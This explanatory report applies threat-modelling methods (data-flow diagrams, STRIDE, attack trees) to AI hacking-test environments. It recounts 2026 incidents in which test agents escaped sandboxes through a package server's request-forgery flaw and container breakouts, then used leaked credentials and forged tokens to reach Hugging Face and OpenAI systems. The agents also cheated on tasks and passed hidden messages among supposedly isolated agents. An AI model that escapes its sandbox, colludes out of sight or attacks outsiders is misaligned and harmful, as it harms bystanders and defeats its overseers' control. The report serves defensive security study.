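# Threat modelling for AI vendors' test environments and insider risk in the AI supply chain

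## Why vendors test AI models with safeguards removed, and who is exposed

Threat modelling is a computer security practice in which engineers work out, before any attack, what in a system needs protection, from whom, by which routes harm could come and what blocks those routes. They usually apply it to systems that hold something valuable, such as a payment network. AI vendors, the companies that develop AI models and supply them to customers, also run test environments, a less familiar kind of system in which they give a model dangerous tasks, many of them hacking tasks, to see how well it does. The vendor, or an outside organisation working with it, connects the model to tools so that it can run commands and act over many steps (the model and tools together are called an agent), gives it a target, and switches off some of the protections that the released product has.

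In 2026, AI agents in hacking tests run by the vendors OpenAI and Anthropic and by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached real systems whose owners had no part in the tests (OpenAI, 2026; Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026; AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). OpenAI's agents broke out of the test environment through a flaw in supporting software, Anthropic's found an internet connection accidentally left open, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

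### What a capability test measures

A capability test measures the most a model can do. In ordinary use, the vendor's safeguards limit what customers can get out of the model, which may be far less than it can do.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how one such protection works. A small detector, called a probe, monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes on anything that looks like hacking to a classifier, a separate language model that Anthropic trained for this purpose. The outputs of the probe and the classifier together determine whether the conversation is blocked. On most of Anthropic's products, the flagged request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A hacking test of the finished product would therefore mostly measure the classifier or the older model.

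*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) tested whether agents could turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of them with the company's filters off and none with the default filters on. The filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the agent used any tools, and the rest never got beyond reconnaissance. Testing only with the filters on would therefore have missed GPT-5.5's ability to write exploits.

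Anthropic reported much the same for the earlier Claude Mythos 5, which it released to the public, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. In a test of attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the Fable safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns. In a similar test on Firefox, with some of the browser's own defences removed, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a complete exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%. Opus 4.8, the stand-in, did so in 8.8%. Anthropic gave no hacking scores for Fable 5 but called its performance "nearly identical" to that of Opus 4.8. The tenfold gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without safeguards is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one given how often the safeguards fired.

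Safeguards also distort results on tests unrelated to hacking. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of long, many-step tasks on which Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The safeguards misclassified science questions as cybersecurity or biology.

A model's score without filters matters even if customers only use the filtered version, because filters fail. In findings that Anthropic published, AISI's testers took only a few hours to get past Fable 5's safeguards and obtain answers to single hacking questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but not whole tasks reliably. Anthropic also offers the less restricted Mythos 5 to vetted organisations for security work. A vendor also needs to know what its model can do unfiltered to judge how strong the filters must be, which is the reason OpenAI gives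 for running its hacking tests without them.

Removing the filters also removes protection for people who have nothing to do with the test. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did to real companies. After its own incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the instructions and software around the released ChatGPT could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. Both findings are the vendors' own estimates, made after the incidents. If they are even roughly right, a test with reduced safeguards relies almost entirely on the isolation of the test environment to protect outsiders.

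### Classifiers off, or refusals gone

"Safeguards off" can describe two different models. Classifiers run outside the model, so a vendor can disable them for one tester and leave them on for everyone else. Refusal training is part of the model, which will still decline harmful requests when the classifiers are off. To remove those refusals too, the vendor needs a separate version of the model, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only".

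Wang and colleagues ran their tests under access programmes that remove only the filters, and GPT-5.4 still refused 36 times on safety grounds. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, refused 23 times. Such refusals lower a score as a classifier does, so a tester who wants to measure a model's full capability has a reason to ask for the helpful-only version. Anthropic says its outside testers may receive a model with harmlessness training, one without it, or both.

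Public accounts often blur the difference between a helpful-only model and a model that keeps its safety training but runs without external safeguards. Anthropic's system card describes the helpful-only version as having no safeguards and, in the next paragraph, describes Mythos 5.1 the same way, yet it also reports that Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. OpenAI wrote that its models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", which could describe either kind of model. Anthropic was clearer about its own incidents, saying that the models were not helpful-only and had kept their safety training, but lacked the classifiers and the usual monitoring. Those models still got into real systems. It would be unwise to assume that a helpful-only model in the same position would have done less.

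### One hacking test from start to finish

Many hacking tests are modelled on capture-the-flag, an exercise that human security specialists use for training. The organisers hide a secret, the flag, on a machine, and the player has to break in and retrieve it.

In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 100 such tasks from real flaws in 53 open-source projects. The agent receives two compiled copies of a program, one with a flaw and one in which the developers have fixed it, but no source code or description of the flaw. It has to work out the flaw from the fix, then attack a machine that still runs the old copy, as a criminal might in the weeks before everyone has installed an update.

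The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, and Kimi Code running Kimi K3. Each agent had a nominal budget of 1,000 calls to its model per attempt. The agent runs commands in two containers, which are isolated environments on a computer. One has tools for taking compiled programs apart, and the other lets the agent run and debug the old program. A third container, the target, runs the flawed program under an account with few privileges and holds a newly generated flag that belongs to the administrator account. The program isn't supposed to read that flag, so an agent that retrieves it has normally forced the program to do something its designers never allowed.

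All this happens in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine whatever runs inside it. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions. In CyberBinGym, the containers share an internal network, and only a proxy, which relays and filters traffic, connects to the outside. The proxy permits traffic to the services that run the models, to PyPI (the public registry of Python software) and to the official Ubuntu and Debian software repositories. So even a careful sandbox has openings, because the model runs on someone else's computers and an agent doing technical work may need to install software.

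The agent is scored on finding the flaw and on exploiting it. To get credit for finding it, the agent must submit an input that crashes the old program in the expected way but leaves the repaired one running. To get credit for exploiting it, the agent must submit the right flag, and the researchers then read the record of the attempt to see how the agent got it. Codex found the flaw in 88% of tasks and exploited it in 20%. Claude Code found it in 85% and exploited it in 6%, while Kimi Code found it in 64% and exploited it in none.

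The read-through is needed because an agent able to break into the victim may also be able to break into the test. It could, for instance, take the flag directly from the environment, and the matching flag would look like success. Wang and colleagues found that unplanned routes are common even inside the target. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them through a different flaw from the one assigned. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, 69 of them by another route. These were not escapes, since the agents' task was to attack the target, but they suggest that test designers should plan for an agent that takes any route it finds, including ones they didn't anticipate.

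### Who takes part, and what each can lose

The vendor can lose the model itself, and with it years of research spending on the model's design, training data and weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence institute RUSI, sorts the dangers of giving outsiders access to a model into seven categories, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen credentials and access that persists. Google, itself a vendor, supported the study, and the categories fit a vendor's worries. Judging by their names, all seven concern what people might do to the model or get out of it, and none covers harm the model does to a stranger during a test. The study was published in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's disclosure.

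Outside evaluators test a vendor's models, usually before release. Hurel and colleagues list several, including METR, which measures how far a model can carry out substantial tasks, Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own aims, and Irregular, which specialises in hacking tests. Governments have also set up evaluators, such as AISI, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. An evaluator depends on vendors for access, so it could lose its business over a leak or a badly built test. Anthropic later counted four incidents involving badly built tests, all built by the same partner.

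Suppliers provide the cloud computers and software that vendors and evaluators use to build a test. For example, OpenAI's sandboxes fetched software packages through JFrog's Artifactory, and a flaw in Artifactory let the agents out. Such a flaw puts the supplier's reputation at risk, and other users of the product may have the same flaw on their own machines until it is fixed.

Customers are at risk because a model under test could get from the vendor's research systems into the systems that hold their accounts and any files they store with the vendor. Anthropic says that its hacking tests run on dedicated infrastructure with no access to customer data, and OpenAI says that its incident had no impact on customer data. Customers have no simple way to confirm either claim.

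Bystanders are organisations and people affected by a test they have no part in. They have not agreed to it, may not know that the vendor exists, and can lose credentials, data and the time spent cleaning up. They may also fail to notice an intrusion. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report, the two that the company managed to reach had not detected theirs. A bystander can also be a single person, such as the volunteer an agent in AISI's test tried to trick into accepting malicious code.

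One organisation can hold several of these positions at once. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, when OpenAI's agents broke into it.

### The four questions of threat modelling

Security engineers usually build a threat model by answering four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do well enough?

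For a test like CyberBinGym, the answer to "what are we building" is a diagram of the containers, the victim, the proxy, the scoring system and the outside services, showing who can log in to each. Answering "what can go wrong" means checking each part of that diagram. The agent might read the flag from the scoring system, or get further through the proxy than the list of permitted sites suggests. An engineer might leave a connection open, or an evaluator's password might still work after the contract ends.

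To answer "What will we do about it", the vendor matches each of these with a control. In BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University proposed two that OpenAI could have used: asking the agent to look for holes in the sandbox before putting it inside, and having another AI system read its output during the test. Answering "Did we do well enough" requires evidence that the controls work. This step is easy to skip when two organisations share a test and each relies on the other. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every path to the internet beforehand and watching the logs as the tests ran would have helped reveal the open connection sooner.

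A cyber range is a simulated network, typically that of an invented company with invented staff and planted secrets. When a range contains an AI agent that can hack, the danger is already inside, and every system the range can reach needs protection. For years, ranges seemed to need less protection than a payroll server because their contents were worthless to a thief and would embarrass nobody if leaked. That reasoning assumes that harm comes from outsiders seeking what the system holds.

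Both Anthropic and AISI drew roughly this lesson after their incidents. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it was too slow to revisit that judgement as the models improved. Simulated environments may even add to the danger. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and for much of the time they mistook the real companies they found for part of the exercise.

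Models don't have to be the best at hacking to pose this problem. Claude Opus 4.7 solved just 7 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, yet it is one of the models that got into a real company's systems. Anthropic says that its models needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15 tasks, and an early version of it had reached outside systems as far back as January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The scores probably understate Opus 4.7's ability, because it often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was unusable. But a low score wouldn't justify relaxing the sandbox in any case, because ExploitGym's tasks involve attacking browsers and operating systems that experts have spent decades hardening, and a bystander with a weak password is a far easier target.

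## Trust boundaries around a test environment

Engineers usually answer the first question of threat modelling, "what are we building", with a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's parts and the data and commands that pass between them. Engineers can use it to see which parts can affect which others, directly or indirectly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took an indirect route out of a sandbox that had no internet access. The sandbox could reach a server that stored software packages, and that server could reach the internet.

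### Drawing the diagram

*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes Microsoft's version of the method, which uses four basic symbols. A process is a running program. A data store is anything that keeps data, such as a file or a database. An interactor is a person or outside system that interacts with the system but isn't part of it. Teaching notes from the University of Minnesota describe it as something the designers don't get to design. A data flow is a one-way arrow showing what moves between these. A dotted line marks each trust boundary, where data or commands pass between parts that the designers trust to different degrees.

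Material on threat modelling from Tufts University lists common places to draw a trust boundary, including the edges of containers, virtual machines (simulated computers, each with its own operating system) and private networks. A request that crosses a boundary often needs a check on who sent it and whether they have permission. The receiving side may also have to treat the data as hostile until it has checked it.

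For a test like CyberBinGym, the drawing could start with the agent's two containers. Arrows show commands coming in from the model, which runs on someone else's computers, and results going back. Other arrows run from the containers to the target machine, the scoring system and the proxy, and from the proxy to the public software registries. The flag is a data store inside the target. Dotted lines go around each container, around the machine that hosts them all, and between the proxy and the internet.

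Hernan and colleagues give rules for catching mistakes in data flow diagrams that work well for test environments. Every data store needs a reader as well as a writer. If the diagram of a hacking test has an arrow into the activity log but none out, nobody is watching the test. Similar parts can share one symbol only if they sit inside the same trust boundary. A vendor that runs a thousand identical sandboxes will be tempted to draw just one, but that diagram can't show a channel between two sandboxes.

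Another rule is to model anything on the other side of a trust boundary as an outsider that could do anything. An engineer modelling the package server should therefore assume that the sandbox can send it any request, including ones no package installer would send.

Placing trust boundaries is partly a matter of judgement, and Hernan and colleagues call them perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. They point out that people who trust a dentist with their teeth probably wouldn't let the same dentist work on their car. Similarly, a company may have good reason to trust a package server to deliver the right software but no reason to trust it to contain an attacker.

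### STRIDE at one boundary

Once the diagram is finished, the engineers need a way to find threats without relying on memory. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, named after their initials. Hernan and colleagues apply it to each element of the diagram. All six threats can affect a process. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, while interactors are open to spoofing and repudiation. UC Davis, in its guidelines for software developers, also mentions a variant that applies the checklist to each interaction.

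The table below applies the list to the boundary between a sandbox and the package server it installs software from. The short definitions follow Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*.

| Threat | Question to ask at this boundary |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (claiming a false identity) | Could an agent log in to the package server as another agent, or as an administrator? |
| Tampering (changing data without permission) | Could it replace a stored package that other machines will install? |
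| Repudiation (acting, then denying it) | If many agents share one login, would the records show which of them sent a request? |
| Information disclosure (leaking data) | Could it read other agents' files, or keys that the server keeps? |
| Denial of service (crashing or overloading) | Could it bring the server down and stop everyone else's work? |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining extra rights) | Could it go from installing packages to running its own commands on the server? |

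These questions apply to any shared server, but they matter more here because the vendor has deliberately put a skilled attacker in the sandbox.

STRIDE also has a known gap. Hernan and colleagues concede that showing each part of a system is safe alone doesn't prove the whole system is safe. Threats often appear only when someone joins two systems, because the join breaks an assumption that one of them relied on.

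### Transitive paths

A transitive path is an indirect way out of an environment, through a service that the environment is allowed to reach and that can itself reach further. Suppose the rules let the sandbox connect to a package server and let the package server connect to the internet, but don't let the sandbox connect to the internet directly. If an agent can get the package server to send requests for it, the agent still has internet access, and a firewall that checks only the sandbox's own traffic won't detect this.

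Engineers find these paths by starting at the agent's container in the system diagram and following every arrow from it, then every arrow from each part they reach, until they find no new parts. This gives them a list of everything the agent could reach if each part along the way failed. The list usually includes some things nobody meant to expose, and for each of those the engineers have to identify what would stop the agent and at which step.

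Server-side request forgery, in which an outsider tricks a server into sending a request its operators never intended, is a common weakness that opens such a path. On 27 July INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published an entry for a flaw of this type in Artifactory, the package server that OpenAI used (*CVE-2026-65618*, 2026). Artifactory did not check some web addresses properly, so an attacker could send unauthorised requests through it. INCIBE lists the severity as medium, 6.5 out of 10, but a general score can't reflect where a company has installed the software. If Artifactory is a sandbox's only way out, a medium flaw of this kind could undo the isolation completely.

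### The evidence on OpenAI's incident

OpenAI's technical report is the most complete account of what happened. The agents were working on ExploitGym, and many looked for ways to cheat on tasks they couldn't solve. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but those running on an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

Two other investigations overlap with OpenAI's. Hugging Face reconstructed its side from about 17,600 logged actions. Its replay of them, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, lays out the attack as a chain across trust boundaries. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of individual agents' runs for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their remit did not include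 checking it. The best corroboration is that OpenAI and Hugging Face separately found the same stolen credentials and outside account.

### From the container to the host

OpenAI relied on containers to keep the agents' code away from the underlying machines. On 9 July, an agent gained root access (full administrative control) on the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox. Later that night, a second agent independently did the same. OpenAI does not say what kind of weakness let them out, but it does for a breakout ten days later from a container that ran Artifactory. The underlying operating system had a publicly known flaw, and attack code for it was already circulating. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can remove the separation between all of them.

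The second agent had root access, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it when it tried to connect to the internet from the virtual machine. It then got out through Artifactory. Other agents had already used Artifactory to open a public bug-tracking site on 8 July, the day before the first known container breakout in these runs. A stronger container would therefore probably not have prevented the incident, because agents could reach the internet through Artifactory from inside the container.

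### From the sandbox to the package server

OpenAI let agents install software from its own copy of Artifactory so they wouldn't have to contact public registries directly. In its first statement, quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the company called this a "highly isolated environment" with network access only for installing packages. The assumption was that agents would use Artifactory only to install packages.

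The design had a weakness before any agent attacked it, because all the sandboxes shared one Artifactory server and, until early July, many also shared a login. METR understands that Artifactory was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see others installing packages before any of them had tried to communicate. They then left each other notes on the server, first in files and later in folder names. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

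The software also had ordinary flaws. From June to mid-July, the agents carried out at least five of the six STRIDE threats at this boundary. They forged administrator logins (spoofing), put their own content on the server under a trusted name (tampering), and read the secret key that Artifactory used to sign logins (information disclosure). Their heavy use made the server unavailable on 4 July (denial of service), and they ran their own commands on it (elevation of privilege). The sixth threat, repudiation, is harder to establish. But OpenAI lists poor attribution of a model's network activity among the risks its controls were meant to address, and a login shared by many agents makes attribution harder.

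After the outage, OpenAI rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared login, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators and restricted the requests agents could send. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. Hacking tests resumed the next day, and on 8 July an agent reached the internet again. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about but had not changed the design, in which every sandbox could reach a complicated program that could reach the internet.

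Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving sandboxed agents access to a caching proxy was entirely unnecessary. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it bad design to isolate the agents from each other and then give them all a shared component with network access. OpenAI says in its defence that some work needs packages or web browsing, and that it balanced security against usefulness as it understood the threat at the time.

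The critics have the better case when the tasks are fixed, as in ExploitGym, because the organisers could work out in advance which packages the agents need and preinstall them, but their case is weaker for open-ended work. OpenAI's choice was also not odd, since CyberBinGym lets its agents install software through a proxy too.

### From the package server to the internet

Artifactory had its own internet connection so that it could download packages, and OpenAI assumed it would use the connection only for that. But Artifactory was vulnerable to server-side request forgery, which let agents make it send requests to other addresses. An agent first used it to reach an outside address on 26 May, and after the rebuild agents found new ways to do the same. By 9 July they were relaying requests through it in bulk.

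They also routed some requests from Artifactory through a public web-testing service to a service that takes screenshots of websites, which then fetched pages for them. A list of approved destinations might not have stopped this, because such a list protects a sandbox only if none of the approved sites will forward requests to other sites.

The same problem arose by a different route in May. For some training tasks, OpenAI gave agents web access through a filtered service called WebCache. Agents on one of these tasks found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, used them to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's site, and ran a Google search through it. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July break-in. The episode suggests that any site where strangers can run programs should count as an exit, even when the site itself is harmless.

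OpenAI describes at least four kinds of flaw that the agents exploited in Artifactory. It reported the flaws to JFrog, the maker, and helped check the repairs. JFrog titled its own account *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). Fast repairs help Artifactory's other users, but they can't help a vendor whose agents are the first to find a flaw and use it straight away. In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security passed on reports that attackers were exploiting another Artifactory flaw (*JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)*, 2026). Anyone modelling the threats to a test should therefore assume that the package server will fail at some point, and work out what would stop the agent then.

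### From exposed credentials to other people's accounts

Online platforms generally treat anyone with a valid login as the account's owner or someone acting for the owner. The agents did not have to bypass the login checks, because account holders had left working credentials in public. On 9 July an agent found a login for a software-storage platform, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1, in a public archive of pasted text. On 10 July another agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, all with permission to upload, and posted them for the other agents to use.

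The agents used the Organization 1 account until 13 July to store stolen credentials and attack material. OpenAI found no sign that they had affected the platform beyond that account. They also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left accessible without a login. The application ran CyberGym, another set of hacking tasks, and the agents used it as a base for attacks elsewhere. Modal confirmed that its own platform had not been breached.

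OpenAI had no control at this boundary and could hardly have had one, because the accounts belonged to strangers and other companies ran the checks on them. The last boundary a vendor controls is between its own systems and the internet. Once agents cross it, their success depends on how careful everyone else has been, and somebody on a platform with many users will have leaked a password.

### From those accounts into Hugging Face's production systems

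Anyone with an account can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, and the company's servers then process the file automatically. The software was designed to read datasets, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the break-in to two places where it would run instructions hidden in an upload. Trusting input from strangers is a very old weakness in software. The processing servers also held, or could obtain, permissions well beyond what reading datasets requires.

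The agents used these to run their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, and got root access on at least one of the underlying machines. They then moved into Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines that run containers managed by Kubernetes. OpenAI describes the result as administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster, but adds in its detailed account that this access was read-only. In another cluster, the agents created a container with full access to the host machine's files. It took them less than 13 hours to get from the first worker to this point.

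InfoQ's *Swarm of OpenAI Agents Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox* reports that the agents also collected passwords and keys, including 136 production keys that had been stored together. One key let them into Hugging Face's VPN, the private network for its staff and servers, and they used it to download four private code repositories. They also submitted a draft change to the code in one private repository, but the draft was closed before it became part of any product.

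InfoQ also reports that customer data remained untouched, a stronger claim than Hugging Face's own findings support. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or CyberGym, and some records about search queries. OpenAI, too, says that private material was taken, and mentions a GPT-5.6 agent that copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. The agents did not access most customers' data because they were searching for specific material. Nothing in either company's account suggests that the other customers' private files were better protected.

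### What the agents reached inside OpenAI

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI reports this attack separately because it did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in, but it finally triggered the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

On 9 July an agent replaced a stored container image, the template from which a new container starts, with its own version under the trusted name. It did this so that the machine it was supposed to hack would start from the altered copy. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine started from it.

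The agents got much further on 19 July. In one run, they used the operating-system flaw mentioned above to take over a machine that hosted Artifactory, then moved on to connected systems. In another, agents running on a different unreleased model made themselves administrators again, using a signing key and code for forging logins with it that earlier agents had left in a part of the server open to anyone. The agents ended up with full administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster in OpenAI's cloud. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this cluster supported the virtual machines that the company's research runs on.

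The agents also read 956 entries in the service where OpenAI keeps passwords and keys for this environment, including the master keys to Artifactory and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They set up new public entry points in OpenAI's cloud, which may have exposed some internal systems to traffic from the internet. An isolation plan that considers only how an agent might escape would miss the risk that it could give outsiders access.

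OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data or how its products worked. That is plausible, because the cluster was used for research and the agents were looking for test answers. But OpenAI does not describe the boundary between its research cloud and the systems that hold customer data, or say what most of the 956 secrets gave access to. It is also unclear whether anyone outside the company has checked the claim. METR says its investigation did not cover the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI says that the security company CrowdStrike validated its key findings, but not whether this claim was one of them.

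### Six routes to customer systems

If agents crossed from the research cloud into the product, OpenAI's customers would be in the same position as Hugging Face's customers were. The table lists six routes by which a test could reach the customers of the vendor running it. "Used" means the agents took a route of that kind in July, and "came near" means they got as far as tampering with something at the start of it. According to OpenAI, the agents did not reach its customers by any of the six routes.

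| Route | How a test could reach customers | July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet | The agent attacks the vendor's public services or a customer's own systems, as any outsider could | Used, against Hugging Face and others |
| Shared identities or keys | A login or key found in the test environment also works where customer data is kept | Used, in OpenAI's research systems and at Hugging Face |
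| Private network links | A VPN or similar link joins the test environment to product systems | Used, at Hugging Face |
| Release and software-package pipeline | The agent alters software that later goes into the product | Came near |
| Customer data copied into tests | Real conversations or files are already in the sandbox | Not touched |
| Vendor connections into customer accounts | The agent takes over access that customers have given the vendor to their email, files or code | Not touched |

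Blocking access to the open internet would have protected the bystanders but done little about the other routes. An agent could use a shared key or a private link to get from a research cluster to a customer database without its traffic ever leaving the vendor's network.

OpenAI's customers probably came closest to harm through the stolen credentials. After reading the 956 secrets, the agents tested what some of these credentials let them do. If one had also opened a product system, the separation between research and product would have depended on whether an agent thought to try it there.

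The agents used a private link, Hugging Face's VPN, to get past the network protections around Hugging Face's code. OpenAI reports nothing comparable in its own systems, but it lists private links among the possible transitive paths out of its research systems, and it deleted those between its research containers and WebCache.

The agents came near customers through the software pipeline. At OpenAI they replaced a trusted image and stole credentials for the system that automatically builds and tests software for the research containers. At Hugging Face they triggered a similar automated process with code they had changed. Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. The image at OpenAI belonged to a hacking test, so it would have endangered customers only if OpenAI's products drew on the same server, which OpenAI describes as part of its research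 environment. The technique was still that of a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder corrupts software that others will trust and install. A vendor that builds its products from the same package store as its tests would have no boundary between the two at that point.

A vendor might copy real customer data, such as support tickets or code, into a sandbox to make a test more realistic. The data is then on the agent's side of the trust boundary, so the agent can reach it without escaping, and any later leak from the test becomes a leak of that data. OpenAI mentions no customer data in the ExploitGym sandboxes.

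OpenAI also does not mention connections into its customers' accounts, such as the permission a customer gives an AI assistant to read a mailbox or change a code repository. The Hugging Face incident partly illustrates how an attack through such connections would work. The agents used Hugging Face's own signing key to forge a token, then used the token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account without needing anything from that user. An agent could take much more from an AI vendor that stores working permissions to thousands of mailboxes and code repositories, and the customers' passwords would not protect them.

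## Attack trees and what their numbers can show

An agent needs only one of the six routes to reach customer systems, but most routes require several things to go wrong. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the alternative ways of reaching it, and each of those into the steps the attacker must complete. Engineers can then estimate how likely or costly each step is and use the estimates to calculate the likelihood or cost of reaching the goal.

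### Schneier's safe

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with the example of a thief opening a safe. The goal is the root, at the top of the diagram. Below it are four ways to open the safe: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it will open easily later. Any one of them is enough, so they meet in an OR node. Eavesdropping on the combination needs an AND node, because the thief must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. The steps that the engineer doesn't break down further are the leaves.

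The simplest way to use the tree is to mark each leaf as possible or impossible and work upwards. Marked this way, Schneier's imaginary safe has two possible attacks, cutting it open and bribing the owner. The engineer can also give each leaf a cost. An OR node then takes the cost of its cheapest branch, because a sensible thief would choose that one, and an AND node takes the total cost of its steps.

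An engineer can use the costs in an attack tree to test defences on paper. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack on a safe that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Suppose the company pays that person more, so that a bribe now costs $80,000. The cheapest such attack then costs $60,000, presumably for hiring thugs to threaten the person. The pay rise therefore adds $60,000 to the cost of a bribe but only $40,000 to the cost of the cheapest attack without special equipment.

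Budde and Stoelinga (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, give similar rules for time, damage and skill. These are the rules for four common questions:

| Question | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Is the attack possible? | Yes, if any branch is possible | Yes, if every step is possible |
| What does the cheapest attack cost? | The lowest cost | The sum of the costs |
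| How much skill does the easiest attack need? | The lowest level | The highest level |
| How likely is success? | 1 − ∏(1 − p) | The product of the probabilities |

The chance that an OR node succeeds is 1 minus the chance that all its branches fail, which is the product of their individual chances of failure. Both probability rules assume that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another.

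### Different drawings of the same attacks

Two engineers who draw the same attacks as differently shaped trees should still get the same answer. In *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), Mauw and Oostdijk worked out when this holds. They defined the meaning of a tree as the set of complete attacks it describes, where each attack is a collection of leaves. For example, an agent might have to escape from its container and then get out through either a flaw in the proxy or a stolen password. However an engineer draws this tree, it describes two attacks, one that uses the container escape and the proxy flaw, and one that uses the container escape and the stolen password.

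Mauw and Oostdijk proved that working up from the leaves gives the same result however the same attacks are drawn as a tree, if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule as multiplication distributes over addition. The rule for the cheapest attack meets this condition. Adding the cost of the container escape to the cost of the cheaper exit gives the same figure as calculating the cost of both complete attacks and taking the lower one.

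The cost of defending against every attack fails the test, though a vendor might well want that figure. A defender can stop one attack by blocking only the step that is cheapest to block, but has to pay separately to stop each alternative. Suppose it costs 3 units to secure the container, 4 to fix the proxy and 4 to replace the passwords. The tree as drawn above gives the right answer of 3, since securing the container stops everything. Redrawn as two complete attacks, the tree gives 6, because it counts the cost of securing the container twice.

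The total probability of success also fails the condition. Budde and Stoelinga point out that engineers can still calculate it from the leaves up if they handle any overlap between branches correctly. The rules in the table do this when the leaves are independent and each appears only once.

### Adding defences to the tree

Schneier's trees contain only the attacker's steps. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) added nodes for the defender. An engineer can attach a countermeasure to any attack node, then an attack to that countermeasure, and continue for as many rounds as they want.

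Their example is a company that stores data for customers. It protects accounts with passwords, and attackers respond by trying every word in the dictionary. The company then requires complicated passwords, so staff write them on sticky notes or reuse them elsewhere. It also hires a guard to watch the building, but the guard needs keys to every room, which gives intruders someone to bribe, overpower or rob. Like the guard, OpenAI's package server was a safeguard that introduced a weakness, and the agents used it to get out.

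Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, account for a countermeasure by multiplying the attack's chance of success by the chance that the defence fails. They apply this rule to an attack on a server, with an illustrative probability of 0.4 for every action, including the defender's. An insider needs both a connection and a password, so that branch has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Stealing the server has a probability of 0.4. An attack from outside has to get past a firewall, so its probability is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Together, the three branches give the attacker a 62% chance of success. Even a perfect firewall would lower this only to 50%, because a firewall doesn't stop insiders or theft.

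### A tree for one test campaign

Engineers can find attack-tree leaves for a test environment by going through its diagram with the STRIDE checklist. *strideSEA* (2025) describes one such method, which sorts attack scenarios by STRIDE category and uses trees to work out how exploitable each is.

The tree below covers one campaign, meaning a batch of runs on the same set-up. Its root is "a test run reaches a customer system". The figures are illustrative and describe no real vendor. For simplicity, the tree assumes that an agent with a way out always reaches a customer. A fuller tree would make that a separate step, which would lower every figure.

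| Branch | Without an egress check | With an egress check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone leaves egress (outgoing traffic) open by mistake | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| The agent breaks the proxy (0.1) and the firewall (0.1) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
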